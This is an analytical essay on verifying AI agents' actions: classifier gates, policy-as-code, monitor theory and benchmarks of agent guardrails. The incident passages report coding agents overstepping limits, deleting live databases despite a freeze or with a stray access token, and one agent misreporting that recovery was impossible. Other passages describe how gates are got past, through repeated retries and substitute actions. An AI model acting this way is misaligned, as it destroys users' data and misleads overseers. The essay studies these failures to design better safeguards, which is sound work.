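### A model as the gate

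Commands such as `rm -r orders` need to be checked against what the user wanted, and Anthropic uses a model to do this. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that some stopped paying attention over time. In auto mode, introduced in March 2026, a classifier decides instead. By August 2026, auto mode was the default on three of Anthropic's subscription plans, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

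Most actions never reach the classifier. Read-only tools run without a check, and so do edits to files inside the project, since the user can review those through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. More than twenty default rules specify what it should block, such as mass deletions and sending internal data outside.

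The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. Without those results, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. The in-car harness described earlier checks this by comparing identifiers with previous tool results. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

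The decision has two stages. In stage 1, the model answers yes or no in a single token (a word or piece of a word), under instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, stage 2 reviews the same input, reasoning step by step before deciding. A blocked agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

| | Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real calls | Overreaching actions admitted, of 52 real cases | Data leaks admitted, of 1,000 invented cases |
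|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% figure is the most important and the least certain. It is based on about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an Anthropic employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to catch.

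Stage 2 avoids many false blocks but lets through a few more dangerous actions. If one call in 1,000 oversteps what the user wanted, then over 10,000 calls stage 2 prevents about 810 false blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. For a coding agent, a false block usually leads to one retry, so stage 2 is worth using unless the dangerous action does more harm than 800 retries. Suppose the same error rates held for payments, and every block led to a review costing 20. Stage 2 would save about 16,000 in reviews for each additional wrong payment. If that payment was for 50,000 and nobody could recover it, the operator would lose less by using stage 1 alone.

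In most of the false admits that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change awaiting review), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The classifier identified the force-push as destructive but treated the user's request as permission for it. The refund for the cracked kettle was the same kind of mistake, because the customer had asked for help but not for a refund. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

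Anthropic says auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high. But its post gives no error rate for human reviewers, and readers can't infer one from the 93% approval rate, because most of the approved actions were probably fine.

### Five conditions

None of these checks is especially good at recognising a right action. Tests reject correct fixes, the parser accepts almost anything, and the best public figures for a model-based gate include a false-admit rate of 17%. Yet coding agents are useful and most of their mistakes do little lasting harm. That is because checks on code usually operate under five favourable conditions:

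1. A checkable standard exists. Someone has said what counts as right, precisely enough for a program to decide.
2. The relevant state is readable and current. The verifier can read the facts that decide the case, and they still hold when the action takes effect.
3. The action can be tried without consequence, so that the verifier can observe the effect instead of predicting it.
4. Feedback comes quickly, before other work builds on the mistake.
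5. The earlier state can be restored at acceptable cost and in time.

One of these conditions can make up for the lack of another. Auto mode allows edits inside a project without a verdict, because condition 5 makes one unnecessary. A vague standard matters less if the developer can run the program, look at the result and ask for another version. The test harness in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) provides condition 3 for shell commands. It runs each command inside a transaction and undoes the command if the approver blocks it. An approver in such a harness can look at the files that changed instead of guessing from the command's text. But the harness can't undo a request that has already reached an outside service.

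Outside software, several conditions tend to be missing at once. The entries below are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Condition | Code change in a sandbox | Refund | Truck dispatch | Email to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable standard | Tests, often imperfect | Clear for amounts and dates, not for the customer's wishes | Clear for load and address, less so for whether the trip is needed | Little beyond the address |
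| Readable, current state | Nearly all of it | The shop's own records | Records that may lag behind the warehouse | Little about the reader |
| Trial without consequence | Yes | Only of the form and the rules | A simulated route | A preview of the text |
| Quick feedback | Seconds or minutes | Perhaps days, if the customer complains | Hours | Perhaps never |
| Restoration | Exact | If the customer returns the money | The truck, but not the day | None, once she has read it |

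With the email, nothing makes up for a weak standard. The gate has to judge correctly the first time, on incomplete facts and without a trial run, and nobody may ever discover a mistake. A verifier with a 17% false-admit rate is tolerable when it checks code that will run in a sandbox, but would be dangerous if it decided which confidential letters to send.

Some actions outside software are easier to check than some properties of code. A verifier can determine exactly whether a refund exceeds the price of the goods, which is simpler than judging whether a program is easy to maintain. It is therefore reasonable to copy individual checks that developers use wherever the conditions for those checks hold. But it would be a mistake to copy the whole method, which lets an agent try things freely and relies on tests and rollback to find and undo errors afterwards.

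### A difference of degree

One could object that software has the same problem. Commands that destroy live data also pass every compiler and test, so code may differ from other domains only in degree. Two incidents support this objection.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from the coding platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and SaaStr's own account mentions eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and no technical control enforced it. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the app under development and the live app shared one database. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he managed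 to recover the data.

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's live database with one call to Railway, its hosting provider. According to Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent had been working on something unrelated. It found an access token on the user's machine that allowed it to do anything in the account. Railway's system carried out the call because it was well formed and authenticated.

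Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a database deletion made through its website, but deletions made through its programming interface, which agents use, took effect at once. An employee called deletions through the interface immediate and permanent in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a deletion on 13 April. According to Tom's Hardware, the founder confirmed on 27 April that Railway had nevertheless recovered PocketOS's data.

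Both founders had reason to think, for a time, that their data was permanently lost. Lemkin's only evidence was what the agent told him. At PocketOS, the deletion had also made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website. Claims about whether an action can be undone therefore need checking as much as the action itself, preferably before the agent acts.

The boundary separates actions that meet most of the five conditions from actions that don't, so the objection is right that it does not separate software from everything else. Deleting a live database is in the second group, along with payments and emails. Lyu and colleagues heard of a similar case in which thousands of sub-agents lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. The success of coding agents therefore doesn't show that agents can safely run a company's live systems, just as it doesn't show that they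 can safely handle payments.

The objection overlooks how easily the software companies repaired the missing conditions. Replit now gives published apps a separate database, so changes during development no longer directly alter live data, which restores condition 3. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published a week after the PocketOS incident, reports that the 48-hour delay now also applies to deletions through the programming interface, which restores condition 5. Each company could make its repair because it controlled the system where the deletion happened and because data can be copied exactly.

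A shop has no such control over its customers or their banks. Payments may still differ only in degree, because banks could agree to hold or return more of them if they accepted the delay and the cost. But once someone has read a confidential letter, no redesign of the mail system would restore condition 5. Even perfectly restoring data does not undo what happened while it was missing. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the PocketOS founder's account that, after the deletion, some rental firms could not find the records of people arriving to pick up their cars. Railway restored the database within three days, but those people had already arrived by then.

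## Turning rules and instructions into something a machine can check

Developers usually have existing tests, but a shop or a bank mostly has documents written for its staff. A gate can use these documents only after someone has turned them into policy as code, meaning conditions that a program evaluates. For example, a shop's handbook might say, "We refund goods within 14 days if they arrive damaged, except at the manager's discretion." A new employee could apply this rule on her first day because she would fill in what it leaves out, which a program can't do.

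### One refund rule in pieces

The program first needs a typed action, here a refund call with an order number, a whole number of yen and a reason from a fixed list. The types alone rule out a negative amount or a reason that isn't on the list.

Preconditions are facts that must hold before the call, such as a delivery date at most 14 days before the request. Postconditions are facts that must hold afterwards. For example, the order's refunded total should have risen by the amount of the refund, and no other order should have changed. A gate can only predict postconditions, but checking them after the payment can still expose a silent failure.

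Some limits apply to a sequence of actions, so the verifier needs a record of earlier calls. If a customer reports damage to six orders in one month, each refund satisfies the rule by itself, and only a per-customer limit would stop the sixth.

Finally, the verifier should give the reason for its verdict, such as "Refused: delivered 3 February, requested 20 February, 17 days, limit 14." The agent can explain this to the customer or take it to the manager, but if it receives only a "no", it may try again with a different reason code. In Afoud and Wu's design, a verifier that abstains also reports which part of the specification failed and what evidence it inspected.

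Most of the difficulty lies in the words themselves:

| Words in the rule | A condition that a program can evaluate | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "within 14 days" | Request date minus delivery date is at most 14 | Whether a parcel left with a neighbour counts as delivered |
| "arrive damaged" | The reason is "damaged" and a photo exists | Whether the photo shows damage, and whether it happened before delivery |
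| "except" | An "or" between two conditions | Whether the manager may waive the deadline, the damage or both, and whether she may also refuse a refund that meets both |
| "the manager" | The approver has that role in the staff list | Who decides while she is on holiday |
| "discretion" | A record of her decision on this order exists | Whether she decided well |

One reasonable reading gives

$$\text{allow} = (\text{damaged} \land \text{days since delivery} \le 14) \lor \text{manager approved}$$

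"Discretion" is the hardest word to translate into code, because it lets the manager decide on grounds that nobody listed in advance. A program can check that she made a decision and that it covers this order and this amount. If the shop wrote down her grounds as conditions, it would be replacing the rule with one that gives her no discretion. The other open questions can be answered, but the programmer has to choose the answers and may not notice making a choice.

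### What a monitor can enforce

Even a precisely worded rule may be impossible for any gate to enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program just before a step that would break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what has happened so far in the current run, not on what will happen later or what would have happened in a different run. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "nothing bad happens".

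More exactly, let $P$ be the set of runs that a rule permits, and let $\sigma[..i]$ be the first $i$ steps of a run $\sigma$. The rule is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin P$$

In words, every run that breaks the rule does so at a specific step, and no continuation $\tau$ can undo the violation. "No refund while a chargeback is open" is such a rule. The monitor needs two states, "chargeback open" and "no chargeback open", and it blocks any refund in the first.

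A duty does not have this form. Suppose a shop must eventually refund every customer who returns goods. However long a customer has waited, the shop could still pay tomorrow, so there is no step at which the monitor could intervene. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can forbid the seller to do anything except serve her, but the seller can comply by doing nothing.

Adding a deadline to a rule makes violations detectable, but may not let a monitor prevent them. "She gets her money within 14 days" is a safety property, since the shop has definitely broken it if she hasn't been paid by day 15. But the monitor can't prevent that violation, because it can't stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore distinguish actions that a monitor controls from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock.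 A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for some time after a failure, because it controls the logins, but it can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request in time.

Rules about what a message reveals can also fail because a monitor sees only one run of the agent. Suppose a clinic doesn't want to disclose who its patients are, and a man writes to ask whether his wife is one. If she is, the agent answers, "I can't discuss that." If she isn't, it answers, "We have no record of her." The first answer contains no medical information, but it reveals that she is a patient if he knows the agent would otherwise have given the second. To find the leak, a verifier has to compare the run in which she is a patient with the run in which she isn't. Many privacy norms involve comparisons like this.

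The monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as requiring one fixed answer to all such questions. Schneider gives the cruder example of forbidding any message after the program has read a file. This rule prevents the leak but also blocks harmless messages. It would block nearly every message from a support agent that has to read a customer's record before replying. Schneider notes that a rule permitting no runs at all would satisfy every safety property but be useless.

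Later researchers gave monitors the power to suppress actions or insert new ones, as Basin and colleagues describe. Suppose a shop must ship something to every customer it charges. A monitor that can hold actions back could delay the charge until the agent has also ordered the shipment, then release both. (Atomix holds emails back in much the same way.) A monitor that can insert actions could issue an overdue refund itself on day 13, but then somebody has to check the monitor's payments too. Most gates for language models tell the agent why it was refused and let it try again. According to Schneider, this does not make any more rules enforceable.

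Schneider's analysis implies that when several monitors check the same action, it goes through only if all of them allow it. A shop can therefore add a prohibition without changing the existing monitors. But an exception to the 14-day limit has to go inside the monitor that enforces the limit, because a second monitor that checks for the manager's approval can't overrule the first. The analysis also implies that a ban on sending messages works only if the monitor detects every way of sending one. Similarly, an agent that can't issue a refund might give the customer store credit, a discount code or a free replacement instead, and the refund rule wouldn't apply.

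### Letting a model write the rules

The theory takes the formal rule as given. Basin and colleagues require a monitor to stop every run that breaks the rule and leave every compliant run alone, so it makes no false admits or false blocks as measured against that rule. But the rule may not match the handbook. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the natural criterion that both must allow the same actions in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the handbook is ambiguous and gives no definite answer in some of those situations. Schneider advised treating the formal rule like any other software, by deriving its consequences, trying it on scenarios, and watching for unintended results.

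Policies can run to hundreds of lines, so recent systems use a language model to translate them, though they rely on it to different degrees. NOMOS, the compiler by Yu and colleagues, has four passes and uses a model only to extract the rules from the text. Yu and colleagues also describe a system that regenerates its code until it passes a set of tests. A model also supplied the examples behind those tests, so the code and the tests could contain the same misreading of the policy.

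*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents FORGE, which expresses policies in Datalog, a language of logical rules in which two rules with the same conclusion act as an "or". According to Yu and colleagues, a model translates the policies into Datalog, and people review the translation with the help of checks against the source clauses. In 1,968 trials per model on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, enforcement improved compliance and preserved task success where agents tried to break the policy. FORGE's monitor can make about 24,000 decisions a second, so evaluating the rules takes little effort compared with getting them right.

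*Think Before You Act* (2026) shows the translation in more detail. Its system, JevAct, has Claude Opus 4.6 read the policy once and write three things for each tool that changes a record:

- yes/no questions about the conversation, such as whether the user actually asked to cancel the booking or merely enquired about it;
- a logical rule that combines the answers;
- a Python function for whatever the records can settle, such as how many hours ago the customer booked.

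When the agent proposes a change, the function runs, and a smaller model called Kev answers the questions with probabilities.

Translating a policy into checks can introduce errors. A telephone company's policy tells the agent to enable roaming if the customer is travelling. The compiler, working from an early version of its instructions, turned this into a check that passed if roaming was on "or the user is not traveling". The check could therefore seem satisfied when nobody had asked about travel. The compiler is now explicitly instructed that a condition isn't ruled out just because nobody discussed it. The Python code also had bugs at first, such as treating an error message as a customer record. One round of repairs, based on past calls that the code had flagged, reduced the share of correct calls it wrongly blocked from 11.3% to 1.4% on unseen airline tasks.

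The compiler also drops any question that signals a violation in more than 10% of past calls, on the assumption that real violations are rare. This filter removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. Some were probably bad questions, but the assumption is doubtful because 101 of 260 labelled airline calls were wrong. If an agent often breaks one rule, the filter could delete the question that detects it.

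### What JevAct catches

JevAct's clearest gains came on telecom tasks, where an agent guides a customer through fixing a phone. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose for all eight models, from 39% to 56% on average. Agents fail these tasks mainly by giving up too early, and JevAct has a check that blocks a hand-off to a human while required steps remain undone. This works around Schneider's limit, because a monitor that can't force the agent to try every step can still block it from quitting before it has.

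The gain may depend on which model plays the customer. The main experiments used GPT-4.1. With a different model, the result changed by −1.8 points (95% interval −7.9 to +4.4).

On airline tasks, which test whether agents follow the rules when they change bookings, four of six models improved and two got worse. There were only 50 tasks, so one task moves a score by two points. A single-run comparison with GPT-4.1 as the agent gives some idea of what helped:

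| Version | Airline tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50% |
| Every change flagged once, without any check | 50% |
| Kev's answers only | 57% |
| Python code only | 68% |
| Both | 72% |

For this agent, most of the benefit apparently came from ordinary code that reads dates and amounts. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, random flags helped as much as the full gate, so it seems to have benefited from a second chance regardless of the verdict.

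Task success measures a verifier only indirectly, and the 260 labelled airline calls gave a more direct test. Kev's questions caught 32 of the 101 wrong calls and stopped 2 of the 159 right ones. The false-block rate of about 1% is good, but the questions let through about two thirds of the errors. This is partly because JevAct counts an answer as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less, so doubtful calls go through. After two refusals, JevAct also commits the agent's next proposal without checking it. Both defaults keep a conversation moving, but neither would be acceptable for a large wire transfer.

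A better model could catch more of those errors, but 42 of the 101 wrong calls violated no compiled question, so even perfect answers would have missed them. *Think Before You Act* explains that the questions encode the policy, not the user's request. The compiler was instructed to include questions about what the user wanted, and it wrote some, but they could only be general because it wrote them before any customer had said anything.

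### Many refusals, little compliance

Blocking an agent's wrong action doesn't ensure that it then takes the right one. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 simulated airline and retail conversations. In one setup, the agent acted directly. In the other two, the same model also served as planner and verifier, and one of these setups included the policy rules in the verifier's prompt. The verifier was a prompted model, unlike the compiled checks above.

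A task counted as a safe success only if the agent reached the right final state and followed three rules along the way. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before making a change, get her explicit confirmation, and use no invented identifiers.

For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. Yet safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, setup and domain, and reached 5.3% in the other. Safe success was no better without the verifier, at 0% to 2.6%, so the verifier does not explain the low rates. Adding the verifier hardly changed overall success, which ignores the rules, but used two to nearly three times as many tokens.

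Sah and colleagues attribute the low figures mainly to agents that can't find a compliant alternative after a refusal. They support this with a recovery rate near zero on retail tasks, but for GPT-OSS-20B that rate comes from three conversations.

I suspect that the verifier's instructions explain a good part of it. Invented identifiers were by far the most common violation in GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. In one conversation without a verifier, a customer didn't want to give personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the benchmark's database returned an account. A verifier using the published prompt would have approved that lookup, because the prompt requires it to approve every tool that searches for a customer. The reason for this rule is that an agent has to search before it can identify anyone. So the verifier could stop most of what it was told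 to stop and still let through the most frequent violation.

The audit may also be too strict. It counts identifiers that don't appear in data retrieved from the shop's systems, and an order number that a customer reads from her receipt might not appear there either.

Another flaw in the design was that the system accepted the agent's last proposal by default after three refused attempts in one turn. This happened in only 28 conversations, and when Sah and colleagues counted those conversations as failures, at most one success disappeared, so the default doesn't explain the results. In a live payment system, though, an agent could get any payment through such a gate by repeating the request enough times.

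They propose the in-car harness's check on where identifiers came from as a remedy. Both models are small by current standards, and stronger agents may recover from refusals much more often.

### Is writing rules a mechanical job?

Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, are much more optimistic about writing rules. Their gate uses about 250 lines of Python to check the plans of a simulated household robot. For example, the robot must have found an object and have a free hand before picking it up, and a container must be open before the robot puts something into it. The paper describes writing such rules for a new domain as "a mechanical pass over its typed action interface". For each action, the rule writer lists what must be true beforehand and what the action changes.

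The results support this for rules about an action's preconditions. On 38 tasks, the gate blocked 206 actions that would have broken a precondition, and it took 0.008 milliseconds per plan. For a planner with no other safeguards, the share of steps that the simulator accepted rose by about 11 percentage points. The rules don't have to be written by hand. A program that studied which actions had succeeded and failed recovered 14 of the 16 rules, and 13 of 16 in houses it had never seen.

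Part of a refund policy works the same way. The order must exist, the customer must have paid for it, and the refund must not exceed the amount paid. A programmer could use the refund tool's description to write these conditions in an afternoon, and a program could learn some of them from the payment system's error messages.

But a household simulator blocks an attempt to put a potato into a closed fridge, while an airline's tool will cancel a ticket even when the fare rules forbid it. Its logs would record that cancellation as a success, so a program that learned from them would treat such cancellations as allowed. This kind of learning recovers only the rules that the environment enforces, and most of an organisation's policy concerns actions that the environment allows but the organisation doesn't want. Even in the household case, Bui and colleagues found on an independent benchmark that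 the gate made plans more valid but no more likely to achieve the goal.

Exceptions are manageable if somebody has listed them. The airline policy in τ²-bench allows a cancellation on any of four grounds, such as a booking made in the last 24 hours, and a rule can express that exactly by joining the grounds with "or". Open-ended exceptions, like the manager's discretion, have to go to the manager. This adds little to her work if they are rare. If 2% of a shop's 200 daily refund requests need her, she gets four a day.

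Conflicts between rules are harder. Suppose a shop must pay every valid refund within 14 days but must not pay while a chargeback is open, and a chargeback stays open for 60 days. The gate can enforce the prohibition but not the duty, so the refund goes unpaid, although nobody decided that the prohibition should take priority. A program can search formal rules, unlike a handbook, for cases in which no action satisfies them all, and the shop can settle those cases in advance.

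When the law changes, the shop has to start the translation again, and old and new rules are both in force for a while. A change can also cause problems for a compiler that learns from past calls. If JevAct's filter ran on calls from before the change, many of them would break the new rule, and the filter might discard the new question as unreliable. A shop would have to exempt new rules from the filter or collect new calls first.

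Unstated intent is the most serious problem, because better rules don't solve it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating users' requests, as well as standing policies, into formal permissions. For the customer with the cracked kettle, the permission would cover only a replacement. Some payment schemes already work from a record of what the buyer authorised. But the translation can repeat the agent's misreading, and a proof that the gate follows its rules would not reveal that mistake or show whether the kettle is really in the warehouse.

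The shop could instead ask her, "Do you want 3,980 yen back, or another kettle by Saturday?" A program could then compare her answer with the proposed call. Answering takes her a moment, and the question works only if the shop has thought of the options she might want.

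## Knowing the facts and predicting the effect

Suppose the shop asks the customer what she wants, and she chooses another kettle, delivered by Saturday. The proposed dispatch matches her wish and every rule in the handbook, and the stock record shows one kettle left. The verifier could still be wrong to approve it, because there may be no kettle on the shelf, someone else may buy it before the picker gets there, or the van may not arrive until Monday. Better rules don't prevent these errors, because the verifier needs true facts and a good prediction of what will happen.

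### Records that are wrong, self-serving or old

The stock record is wrong if somebody dropped the kettle and never reported it. A verifier separate from the agent would not catch the error, because both read the same record. Adding a second verifier that reads the same database would not help either.

Sometimes the party being checked supplies the record. The refund verifier described earlier requires evidence of damage. If the agent can write to the order's notes, it may summarise an ambiguous message as "damage confirmed", and a verifier that reads the notes would treat the agent's misreading as evidence. The photo is also weak evidence because it comes from the customer who wants the money, as are the bank details on an invoice, which come from whoever wants to be paid. A verifier should therefore have a record of who wrote each field and when. For a 3,980 yen refund, a shop may sensibly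 accept the customer's photo, because inspecting the kettle would cost more than the occasional false claim. For a payment of 50,000, the verifier should abstain until someone with nothing to gain has confirmed the decisive fact.

Even a correct record describes the past. Security researchers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The gate reads "one kettle left" at 10:00, another customer buys it at 10:01, and the dispatch order goes out at 10:02 for a kettle that the shop no longer has. If such changes happen at random, at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance that a fact has changed after a delay $t$ is

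$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If a kettle sells every two hours on average, the chance of a sale between the stock check and the dispatch is about 0.01% when the delay is one second, but 86% when the dispatch waits four hours for a manager's approval. Human review therefore gives the stock figure more time to become outdated, so a gate that checks stock only before sending the request to the manager provides little protection.

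The simplest remedy is to check as late as possible. The desktop may have changed since anyone last tested the procedure, so Suh and colleagues placed their verifier directly before each step that modifies something. This shortens the time between the check and the action, but a dialog box can still appear between the screenshot and the click.

To close the gap, the system that holds the record has to check and act in one step. The agent sends a single instruction, "reserve a kettle if at least one is free", instead of reading the stock and then ordering the dispatch. The database prevents any other change to the stock between the check and the reservation. Code edits that quote the text they replace work similarly, because they fail if the file has changed. Both methods need support from whoever runs the system, and a courier's website may not offer such an instruction.

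The shop could also reserve the kettle while the manager decides, at the risk of turning away another buyer. But the customer might still give up waiting and buy a kettle elsewhere on Friday. The dispatch would then be wrong, even though the shop's records hadn't changed.

Holding back an irreversible action gives time for corrections to arrive, but the facts it relies on can change in the meantime. An email saying "Your kettle leaves today" may be true when it enters the outbox but false by the time it is sent. The gate therefore has to repeat its checks at the moment of release.

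### A contract that can't see the parcel

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when a condition is met. It follows its rules exactly but can't check whether the facts it relies on are true. Many computers run the same contract and must reach the same result. If each one looked up a courier's web page, they might see different answers, so the contract can use only data that is already on the chain.

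Suppose a buyer puts 50,000 into a blockchain contract that pays the seller once the goods arrive. The code might contain only the rule "if delivered, pay". It has no access to events outside the blockchain, so somebody has to report the delivery to it. Programmers call that reporter an oracle, and they call the difficulty of trusting it the oracle problem. If the oracle reports a delivery because the van passed the buyer's gate, the contract pays as written, and the buyer can't get the money back unless the seller returns it.

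One answer is to ask several oracles and follow the majority. If each of three oracles is wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

of cases. If all three copy the courier's tracking page, the figure stays at 5%. Another answer is to make oracles deposit money that they lose if they report falsely, but then somebody has to establish the truth in order to punish them, and a large enough bribe can still exceed the deposit.

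Verifiers outside blockchains have the same limitation. The refund verifier in Python also reads a field called "delivered" and can't check whether the order arrived. But it runs in a company whose staff can correct the field and phone the customer, while a smart contract usually has nobody who can do this.

### Trying it out, and why that stops working

Even with true facts, the verifier has to predict what the action will do. For a database change, it can often find out by trying the change and then undoing it. Suppose an agent wants to mark all orders from last March as closed. The database can run the command inside a transaction, report that it changed 1,204 orders, and then undo everything. If the shop had only 300 orders that March, the verifier has found a mistake. The trial predicts the real change well because the same program processes both, and running the trial doesn't alter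 how the program behaves afterward.

The effect of a market order is hard to predict because other people can react to it. An agent is about to buy 10,000 shares, and sellers currently offer 2,000 at 10.00, 3,000 at 10.05 and 5,000 at 10.20. A simulation that fills the order from these offers gives an average price of 10.115, which is correct if nobody reacts. But once the first 2,000 shares trade, the other sellers can see that somebody is buying, and they may withdraw their offers or raise their prices. To account for this, the simulation would have to predict what the sellers will do, while they are trying to predict what buyers like this agent will do.

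Delivery networks have the same problem in a milder form. A detour may save a truck 20 minutes in simulation, but if every carrier uses the same traffic data, they all take the detour and it becomes congested. The destination warehouse may also have given the truck's loading bay to someone else. The map and the truck's speed are easy to model, and most of the uncertainty comes from other people's plans.

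Past results can mislead for the same reason. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They say its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles. (This overstates the evidence, since a car with exactly that failure rate would pass the test 37% of the time.) But if human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the test no longer reflects real driving conditions. Customers could likewise respond differently to an agent's emails once they realise that an agent writes them, so an operator's earlier measurements of their responses could mislead.

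### Asking a model what will happen

When an action can't be tried first, a model can guess its effect. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known early test of this, with a dataset of 4,939 actions on 193 real websites. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each site looking for actions that change something. They labelled each action "safe" for trivial effects, "low" for minor and reversible ones, and "high" for significant or irreversible ones, such as deleting an account or sending an email. A model was then given the page and the proposed action and had to predict the annotators' label.

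The annotators carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise tell how risky it was, and they could revise the label afterwards. So even trained people sometimes had to click a button to find out what it did. A gate can't do this because it has to decide before the action is carried out.

GPT-4o was the most accurate model without special training, averaging 57.5% accuracy. Zheng and colleagues write in their summary that frontier models caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Their detailed results show one exception. On one group of sites, GPT-4o-mini caught 79.5% of the high-risk actions but recognised only 22% of the low-risk ones. Models that reasoned at length were more accurate overall than their counterparts but tended to miss more of the high-risk actions. Training a small open model on the dataset raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and the share of high-risk actions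 it caught from 20% to 76%. It caught only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the training data left out.

These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better, but one of the errors is likely to persist. A model rated a click on "Checkout" as high risk because the word suggests a purchase, but on that site the button didn't place the order. Whether such a button places the order depends on the website's code, and the page the model sees may not show what the button does.

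*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, suggests that a prediction can be plausible and still be of little use to a gate. In its example, an agent installs a software update. The prediction "the update will be installed successfully" is plausible but omits that the update comes from an unverified source, which should decide the case. People judged 86.1% of 3,000 predictions from ten open models to be plausible, but on the unsafe cases in that sample, the models' predictions included only 23% to 38% of the deciding evidence.

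Each case also required a decision to execute the action, ask for clarification or block it, under a written policy. Hu and colleagues compared several models on 300 cases:

| Model | Deciding evidence stated | Unsafe actions admitted | "Ask" cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 23% | 11% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 4% | 15% |
| WebSynthesis-Qwen3-8B | 27% | 0% | 0% |
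| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24% | 0.4% | 88% |

WebSynthesis, a small model built to predict websites, admitted no unsafe actions here, but it also blocked every case in which it should have asked. An operator who looked only at false admits would think it perfect. The comparison between the models is less trustworthy. It would be surprising if a small Llama model from 2024 really had better judgement than GPT-5.6. Hu and colleagues warn that the commercial models ran with different settings, and there were only about 40 "ask" cases.

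A model that states more of the deciding evidence doesn't necessarily make better decisions. Hu and colleagues trained the Llama model to report this evidence, and the share it stated rose from 23% to 88% on the full test of 3,000 cases. But it then recognised almost none of the "ask" cases, down from 74% before training. Adjusting how the model's scores turn into decisions repaired most of the damage on average. On a finer test of 30 sets of three matched cases, one for each decision, the best repaired system, which combined two models, got all three right in only 9% of the sets. As with Anthropic's classifier, noticing a risky action is easier than judging whether the user agreed to it.

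### Does prediction make agents safer?

Several recent guardrails, such as *SafePred* (2026), have a world model predict an action's consequences before the agent acts. The world model is usually just a language model instructed to forecast. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, using four models on simulated office workflows and household tasks. Each model worked without predictions, then with predictions it could consult or ignore, and finally with predictions that could block an action.

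On the office workflows, optional predictions had little overall effect on the safety score, which rose for two models and fell for two. Predictions that could block an action raised the score for all four models, by 3 to 10 points out of 100, a more encouraging result than the paper's title suggests. But blocking predictions also required about six times as many tokens, and two of the models completed noticeably fewer tasks. On the household tasks, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and fell for the other three models.

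Zhao and colleagues then changed the information the gate gave one of the agents, Qwen3.5-27B, to see what the benefit depended on. In one version, they also replaced the prediction by running each action in a sandbox and checking the result against the safety rules.

| What the gate used (office workflows) | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The model's prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
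| The same kind of verdict, with unrelated text instead of an explanation and advice | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| The opposite verdict | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| A trial in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The gate in the fourth row got the highest safety score even though it blocks what seems safe and admits what seems risky. Its agent finished almost nothing, so it broke few rules. A safety score therefore can't be interpreted without the completion score.

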